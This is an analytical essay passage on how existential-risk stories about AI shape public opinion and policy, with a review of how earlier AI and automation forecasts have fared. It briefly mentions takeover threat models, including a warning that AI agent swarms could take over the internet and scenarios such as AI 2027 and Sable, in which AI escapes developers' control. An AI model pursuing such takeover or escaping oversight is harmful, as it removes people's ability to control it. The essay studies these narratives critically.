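The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the association with science fiction among the things that could spoil discussion of existential risk. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

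*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes how the investor Marc Andreessen ties worries about technology to old tales such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen then promises a future of plenty and argues that more technology can solve any material problem.

Resembling a film doesn't make a warning true or false. An experiment could measure the resemblance's effect on readers by giving them the same warning with a picture of the Terminator, a picture of a data centre or no picture, and asking how seriously they take it.

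### September 2026

In September 2026 the argument reached the White House. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry because he feared companies were racing to build systems they couldn't control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, responded that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than 10 per cent, according to the Romanian news site Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*.

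On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate a slowdown while governments wrote rules. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months, which many people doubted. Altman and the heads of Microsoft and Google's AI laboratory supported his call. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also asked for stronger regulation, according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

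President Trump replied on the Monday that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He called the fears a hoax and a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). That same week, he promised that AI would drive more economic development than oil, gold or the internet.

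Vice President JD Vance told reporters that there were obviously risks, but that companies begging for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". In an interview the same day, he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life as Skynet does. *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026) reports that he also doubted that robots would take every job. He was much more worried about a slow loss of privacy and about AI widening the gap between rich and poor. He said Americans "should not be scared", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026).

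That week Vance also drew on an older story, Frankenstein, on the All-In Podcast. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told the companies, according to The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*. If it was too late to stop, he said, they should build defences and share them with the businesses that needed protection from AI hacking tools. He accepted that Amodei sincerely believed in the danger and wasn't just after rules that would hurt competitors.

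*Frankenstein* suited Vance's argument because the harm in Shelley's novel follows from one man's choices, so responsibility falls on the maker rather than on governments. The story is less helpful if there are several makers, because when one company stops alone, its rivals can carry on.

Coxon admitted that he found it very hard to get across specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone, and said he had to work on it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their story about Sable to provide such a scenario. If the speaker doesn't describe how the disaster would happen, listeners may fall back on the scene they already know, as the students in Budapest did.

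A month later, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer argued in Fortune that people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important (*The death of humanity*, 2026). In his account, they spent 2013 to 2023 predicting mass unemployment and, when the jobs didn't disappear, switched in late 2023 to predicting extinction. He promised readers "the most magical stretch of history" that any generation has lived through.

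Messer's dates don't fit, because Yudkowsky was already discussing the danger with Sam Harris in 2018 and the ARCHES research agenda came out in 2020. Some people, such as Altman, have talked about both jobs and extinction, but many who warn of extinction never based their case on unemployment. Messer also cites an American unemployment rate of about 4.3 to 4.5 per cent, which is good evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment but has almost no bearing on whether people could control a much more capable system.

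### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also say the Terminator story draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines. Britain's House of Lords has also warned policymakers not to let exaggerated apocalyptic fears distract them, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article adds that rich countries worry about future suffering while ignoring people suffering now in poorer ones.

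The argument that warnings about extinction distract from present harms is most convincing when it is about institutions. A government has only so many officials and so much time in parliament. If its best experts spend a year negotiating a treaty on superintelligence, they have less time for people who have lost their benefits because of faulty software. Extinction sounds more serious than a wrong decision about benefits, so it gets priority whenever problems are ranked by how bad they sound. The people warning about it include chief executives, who can easily get a meeting with a minister, while people who have lost their benefits usually can't. This distraction can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the public still cares about present harms.

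Vivid stories may make this worse. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that wonderful stories make AGI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes individuals less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect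 the answers.

As expected, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
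| AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but only the rise of 0.18 in the first study met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so they used a stricter one.

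The fall of 0.42 in the second study, the only result that looks like distraction, just missed statistical significance. The third study was larger and didn't repeat it. Its published figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as big as the earlier one is unlikely, though a small one remains possible. However, half of the participants in the second study were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, while the third study included only Americans, who rated all the statements.

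People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. This is strong evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A participant can rate both kinds of risk 10 out of 10, but a minister has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

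The evidence about institutions is patchy. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that research on present harms informed the European Union's AI law, which governments adopted in 2024, when talk of extinction was already common. But the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before that talk took off. Britain's AI Security Institute studies loss of control as well as misuse, bias and how well society can withstand AI's effects. It is encouraging that its research agenda includes both kinds of danger, but its budget would show more clearly how it divides its money between them.

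Some critics suggest that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms indirectly, by creating excitement about AI and attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this claim. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did attract investors, the critics would still have to explain why more investment means less attention to present harms.

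A politician can use present harms to avoid a question about future ones just as easily as the reverse. Vance brought up privacy and inequality while explaining why he wasn't worried about killer robots. Both are serious problems, and he may well want to solve them.

### Jobs and children move people more than extinction

Campaigners need people to sign petitions and call their representatives, but people who become more concerned don't necessarily do either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people act. They want governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe but doubt that warning the public about extinction is the way to achieve this.

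The survey, conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025, tested 18 messages of similar length on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and the least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average. Because respondents had to choose, they could not give every message a high score, which is a common problem with rating scales.

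Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. The three messages about children got the most consistent results, so the theme seems to matter more than the exact words. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

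Concern alone doesn't explain this order, because people worry about losing control of AI about as much as they worry about its effects on jobs and relationships. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 57 per cent were worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Various polls find that around 60 per cent worry about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their experience. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explains reactions to AI.

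Internet search data suggest something similar. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the well-known statements and summits on AI risk, then rose in August 2025 amid news of a teenager's suicide and his family's lawsuit over a chatbot. However, search figures are volatile, and a jump may not lead to lasting political pressure.

The message test also has limits. It ranked the themes against each other, so existential risk could come last and still persuade some people. Participants didn't have to sign a petition or call anyone, so the test didn't show whether the messages would lead to action. When a theme had only three messages, one bad message could also lower its average. The mental health average fell considerably because of a line about AI as a good therapist that made its user doubt reality.

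The messages had no named speaker either. A sentence about extinction on a survey website may have much less effect than the same sentence from a researcher who has just left Anthropic. The test took place almost a year before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people reacted to him.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children, then use the public pressure to win rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A law passed after a chatbot scandal might require companies to test models before release, pay for independent audits and protect whistleblowers. These measures could also help with a dangerous superintelligence. But politicians might stop at an age limit for chatbots, which would do almost nothing to reduce that danger. Campaigning on jobs has another drawback. People in focus groups cared a great deal about losing work, but they often thought it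 was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem to politics.

The two studies suggest that the Terminator story does not dominate public thinking about AI. Extinction headlines don't reduce people's other worries, and extinction messages are poor at getting people to act. The story's main effect, if it has one, is more likely to be on officials, whom neither study tested.

### What happens when a politician reads a scenario?

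Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Axios. This shows that a detailed scenario can reach the top of government, but Axios doesn't name any decision he made differently because of it.

His later statements suggest *AI 2027* didn't persuade him of much. In September 2026 he said he saw no evidence for a Skynet-like disaster, and he mocked the idea of "a one-world governance structure" for AI. But he took the danger more seriously than Trump, who called it a hoax. *AI 2027* might have contributed to that difference, but so might his conversations with technology companies, or the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

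Stories about AI have had a clearer effect on what governments discuss. In May 2023, leading scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. By November, when Britain held its AI Safety Summit, existential risk had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a speech to the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*. The timing fits the idea that the statement helped put the subject on the agenda. But ChatGPT had come out only six months before the statement, and many governments would have wanted to talk about AI anyway.

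The stories' effect on decisions is harder to document. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied some of its rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Oldenburg and Papyshev see this threshold as reflecting the belief that bigger models are more dangerous, which is common among people who worry about superintelligence. But an official could also have chosen it because it is easy to measure or because it spares small companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

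Better evidence would be a draft policy that officials rewrote after reading a scenario, especially if several of them independently gave the scenario as the reason. Authors and campaigners have an incentive to claim such influence, so their word alone is weak evidence.

### Do extreme stories narrow the choices?

Oldenburg and Papyshev worry more broadly about how these stories affect policy. They compared three texts: one by people who fear extinction, one by an enthusiast for rapid progress, and one by critics of AI's present harms at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants the communities that technology affects to help direct research.

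| Text | What it expects | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity | Governments, together | Create an "off switch" for AI development |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Technology and markets make everyone better off unless regulators get in the way | Entrepreneurs | Build faster |
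| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI deepens existing inequality | Marginalised communities and the researchers who work with them | Redirect research and refuse to build harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three present the future as almost fixed, with one way to change it. Complaints procedures for people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly will seem minor to someone who accepts that the choice is between extinction and an off switch, and an obstacle to someone who accepts Andreessen's choice between growth and stagnation. Policies that would help in a less dramatic future then get little attention, even though that future may be the most likely.

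Instead, they want governments to try policies on a small scale, record AI's actual harms and benefits, and revise the rules as they learn. They think the public should have a say throughout, and that people harmed by AI should have a clear way to get compensation.

The evidence that extreme stories have narrowed policy is thin. Three manifestos can't represent a whole debate, and manifestos are one-sided by design. To show that the stories narrowed policy, researchers would have to find officials who considered fewer options after accepting one of them. It is also odd to call a text fatalistic when it predicts disaster only if people fail to act. Such a prediction is meant to change what happens, like a doctor's warning that a patient will die young unless they stop smoking.

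Extreme stories can also lead people to consider more policies, because some policies make sense only if extreme outcomes are possible. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes tracking nearly every advanced chip in the world, which would waste money if AI never became much more than a good office assistant. A citizen's dividend large enough to replace wages would be pointless if almost everyone still had a well-paid job. A government that refuses to discuss extinction or mass unemployment because they sound like science fiction rejects both policies without examining them.

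Oldenburg and Papyshev anticipate part of this objection. They would still let governments prepare for the worst, but treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate rather than the main basis for policy. Their model is nuclear power, where American regulators estimate the chance of rare disasters and also tighten the rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island. They note that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. But they recognise that people who fear extinction expect no second chance after the worst failure, and they leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds.

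The answer may differ from one policy to another. A city can try out benefits software on a thousand claims, count the mistakes and fix them before anyone else uses it. Two governments could practise inspecting each other's data centres. But they can't run a small trial of losing control of a superintelligence, so they would have to rely on arguments and milder incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, to decide whether to prevent it.

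## How have earlier scenarios turned out?

People have written about machines that end work, or end humanity, for more than a century, so it is possible to check how some of their stories turned out. Even when a story wasn't meant as a prediction, readers can check three things:

- **Dated claims.** If a story has a company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, anyone can look up what the real companies earned.
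- **Causal steps.** An event may happen for reasons the author didn't foresee, in which case the author was partly lucky.
- **Range.** If a set of scenarios runs from slow progress to fast, the real outcome should lie somewhere in between.

A high score on claims with dates attached means little if the claims were otherwise vague. As Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, a specific hypothesis can be valuable even when it is unlikely. An author who makes fifty precise claims and gets half of them right may know more about the future than one who wrote only that AI would have large effects.

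### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), Keynes expected living standards in the richer countries to be four to eight times as high by 2030. He thought people would have so little work left that they might share it out in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. His optimism about solving the economic problem assumed no major wars or population growth.

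A world war began nine years later, and the world's population has since roughly quadrupled. Incomes still rose as he expected. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in 2008 was about 4.4 times its 1930 level in Britain and 5 times in America.

Working hours have fallen far less than Keynes expected. Full-time workers in Britain worked about 47 hours a week around 1930 and work about 37 now. If part-time workers are included, today's average is about 32 hours, still more than twice as many as he expected.

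Keynes was right that people could afford to work less. If 37 hours of work a week now buys 4.4 times the 1930 living standard, 15 hours would buy about 1.8 times, assuming that a worker gets an average share of output and the same hourly pay for a shorter week. This suggests that many people could work the 15-hour week he predicted and live better than their great-grandparents did.

Economists have several explanations for why so few do:

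- People want things that were rare or didn't exist in 1930, such as foreign holidays and modern medicine.
- Some wants depend on what others have. A house near a good school costs more when everyone is richer. Keynes recognised that the desire to be better off than other people might have no limit, but he expected other needs to matter more.
- The gains were uneven. Since the 1970s, typical pay in America has grown more slowly than output per worker, so many people have had less to trade for free time.
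- Few employers offer good fifteen-hour jobs. Hiring and training two people costs more than hiring and training one, and many well-paid professions reward long hours.

People also took some of their leisure in ways that average weekly hours don't show, such as paid holidays, longer education and decades of retirement, so Keynes was less wrong about free time than about the working week. But he assumed that people who could produce enough would mostly stop working, and writers of abundance stories who expect cheap goods to bring leisure assume the same.

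### The jobs that didn't disappear

The Triple Revolution memorandum reached President Johnson in March 1964. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They argued that computers and automatic machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Since most people got their income from a job, many would be unable to buy what the machines made. The signatories wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked.

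American labour statistics show what happened to employment instead.

| Year | Americans with a job | Share of people aged 16 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 69 million | 56% |
| 1974 | 87 million | 58% |
| 1984 | 105 million | 60% |
| 2000 | 137 million | 64% |
| 2024 | 161 million | 60% |

Unemployment fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. Machines replaced many factory and farm workers, but spending on healthcare, education and other services created work that the computers of the time couldn't do. Millions of women also took paid jobs.

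Some losses don't show up in the totals. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work fell from about 97 per cent in 1964 to about 89 per cent in 2024. Automation may be one cause, along with poor health, trade and other changes.

This history is good evidence against the idea that automation must reduce the number of jobs. It is weaker evidence about machines that could do every task, including new ones, because nobody has yet seen an economy with such machines. But anyone who defends the memorandum as merely early should say how long a warning can go unfulfilled before it counts as wrong. The memorandum asked the president to act at once, so sixty years is too long.

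### A blog post from 2021

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024. The yearly counts add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share of correct claims was lower for later years, falling from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024.

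The grader was an outsider but spent only about an hour on the task, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo himself went through the story with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table combines their discussion with the outside grading.

| What Kokotajlo wrote | For | What happened |
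|---|---|---|
| AI revenue repays training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right |
| America and China fight over chip restrictions | 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| New factories start to end the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| Excitement about chatbots fades and their growth slows | 2024 | Wrong |
| Developers improve AI by letting it work for longer, often in teams, rather than by making it bigger | 2025 | Largely right |
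| Propaganda and censorship by AI help split the internet into political camps | 2024–26 | Mostly wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | Too low: Kokotajlo now says billions |
| AI assistants finally become useful | 2026 | Right, but they rarely play video games with their users |

Some of his predictions came true in a different way than he described. He expected companies to produce AI agents by training language models on games, especially the strategy game Diplomacy, but companies used maths, coding and web research instead. He also admits that he should have done some simple sums on costs and revenue, because having an AI watch a video game is expensive and would bring in little extra money.

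Graders can also disagree about the same claim. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The outside evaluation counts this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier told him that some bigger models did appear. Whether he was right depends on what "substantially" means.

The propaganda prediction shows how hard it can be to admit a miss. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this", but later said the effect might be exactly as big as he predicted without anyone realising. That is possible, since people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, but a forecaster shouldn't get credit for an effect that nobody can find.

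Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, was more generous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right," before listing exceptions. "All" overstates a score of 19 out of 35, though that score is impressive for a story written so early.

### Is *AI 2027* on schedule?

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 went at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change that takes one month in the scenario takes about a month and a half in reality.

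The results varied a lot:

- **Coding.** The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's sales reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.
- **Company value.** A leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025 in the story. OpenAI was worth that much as of October.
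- **Competition.** The leading company in the story was three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

The overall figure depends on how the team combined these results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent. The team instead averaged by category, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got a lower figure.

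The result also depends on which version of the forecast the grader uses. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the team's original model that matched the story's dates, but at only 66 per cent of the pace in the faulty graph that titotal criticised. The first comparison is a fairer test of the model, but the graph is the version many readers saw.

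At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more likely.

By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo uses 75. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the team also changed what it measured. It removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on coding, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It is reasonable to drop a test once its date has passed, but the old and new figures aren't directly comparable.

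One score was low because AI Futures Project revised its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research when the project published the story. It lowered the estimate after a METR trial found that early-2025 tools had slowed experienced programmers down. It now thinks AI helped about as much in late 2025 as it had originally thought AI was helping at the start of the year. Progress measured from the original estimate was therefore almost zero, even though the tools improved.

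The political parts of the story have done worse. In the mid-2026 section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and puts enormous effort into getting chips. The authors say this doesn't seem to have happened, although they still think their estimates of China's computing power and technical lag are reasonable. They say their biggest error was their forecast of public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, since AI seems to them to be a much bigger topic than it was a year earlier.

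The team also overestimated how secure the company would be. In the story, OpenBrain can keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by this point. The team doesn't think Anthropic or OpenAI should be rated that secure as long as neither is secure against AI agents.

Outside checks are less thorough. The LessWrong post *Agents lag behind AI 2027’s schedule* argues that AI agents were behind the scenario's timetable, but a commenter doubted one of the relevant tests. The newsletter Second Thoughts also assessed the scenario. When one of its readers cited a revenue score of 80 per cent, a member of the *AI 2027* team replied that this figure averaged revenue, which was ahead of schedule, with company value, which had been behind.

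Another reader pointed out a larger gap in the grading. People can score sales and test results but can't easily score claims about whether an AI shares its developers' goals until something goes wrong. The ending of *AI 2027* depends mostly on such claims. A good score for 2025 and 2026, when the story mostly follows existing trends, is also weak evidence for the intelligence explosion.

### Britain's range moved

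The British government's first scenarios, from 2023, described the world in 2030, so it is too early to judge them fully. But officials have already changed their minds about what is plausible. In 2023, the Government Office for Science left superintelligence out of its five main scenarios and treated it as an unlikely wildcard. A companion government paper said that nobody could rule out an existential threat from AI, but that many experts thought it highly unlikely.

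The 2026 edition includes a full superintelligence scenario, Take-Off, and the Government Office for Science lists potentially existential harm among its key findings. Officials haven't said that either is likely, but they have added a future they once treated as marginal to those that departments should plan for.

AI Disappoints, the scenario at the other end of the old range, also looks doubtful. The largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. Investors haven't lost interest yet, though they still could before 2030.

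Officials were right to revise the scenarios, but the revision shows a weakness in testing policies against them. A department that tested its plans only against the five scenarios of 2023 would have missed a future that the same office took seriously three years later.

### Forecasters who guessed too low

Forecasters who give numbers have had similar trouble. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for forecasters to predict what AI's best score would be in June 2022 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13 per cent, and the actual score was about 50 per cent.

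In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

One wrong input can make a whole forecast wrong. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of older forecasts made by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. They predicted AI spending and the price of computing power well, but assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. The review puts the real figure at 200 per cent. Over five years, efficiency would grow less than 4-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the real one. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an easy image-recognition task, where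 researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

Forecasters sometimes guess too high. People in a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best score on the SWE-bench Verified test to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, and it reached 81, but they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response to overshooting.

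Forecasts soon erred on the low side again. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews the forecasts its author made that January. By March, the forecast of how long a task AI could complete already looked too low. Someone who had responded to 2025 by lowering every forecast would have done worse in 2026.

### What does the record support?

The forecasts here were most accurate about technical trends and least accurate about how people and governments would respond. Keynes was right about productivity but wrong about working hours. Kokotajlo foresaw AI agents but not the political uses of AI, and his team predicted China's technology better than its government's decisions. The outside grader of "What 2026 Looks Like" also had the impression that its technical claims were more accurate than its social ones.

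But there are exceptions on both sides. Forecasters badly underestimated technical progress in maths, and Kokotajlo was wrong about chip factories, which take a long time to build. Writers have both underestimated and overestimated AI's effects on society. Kokotajlo expected too few chatbot users, while Leopold Aschenbrenner expected too much revenue. According to *How did Leo do*, he predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure was $60 billion.

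The choice of cases also makes scenario writers look better than they are. People remember "What 2026 Looks Like" because it did well. If 200 people had written such stories in 2021, each with a 1 in 100 chance of doing equally well by luck, we would expect about two of them to do so. *2025 in AI predictions* collects some less successful claims. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which the collection marks as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2025, and none did.

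*AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's judgement, because he published it after people had begun to notice his earlier success. Progress at 65 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace is too slow to meet the date in the title, but someone who had been right once by luck would usually not come this close a second time. The result would be stronger evidence if outsiders had chosen the measures in advance and done the grading. They could still check the grading, because the team has published its calculations and several unflattering results.

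The team's changing forecasts also make the record harder to judge. Its expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something new, but a grader has to score the estimate they gave at the time rather than whichever one later looks best.

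A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people heeded the warning. If a government reads a story about a dangerous race and prevents the race, the prediction was wrong but useful. An author who takes credit for this has to show what people did differently. The Triple Revolution memorandum fails this test, because America never adopted the guaranteed income its signatories wanted, and the mass unemployment it predicted still didn't arrive.

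This problem will grow if governments start to restrain AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically possible. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by their dates, they could say that regulation delayed it, and they might be right. They could make the forecast easier to score by saying now which laws or pauses would count as a delay, and roughly how many months each would add.
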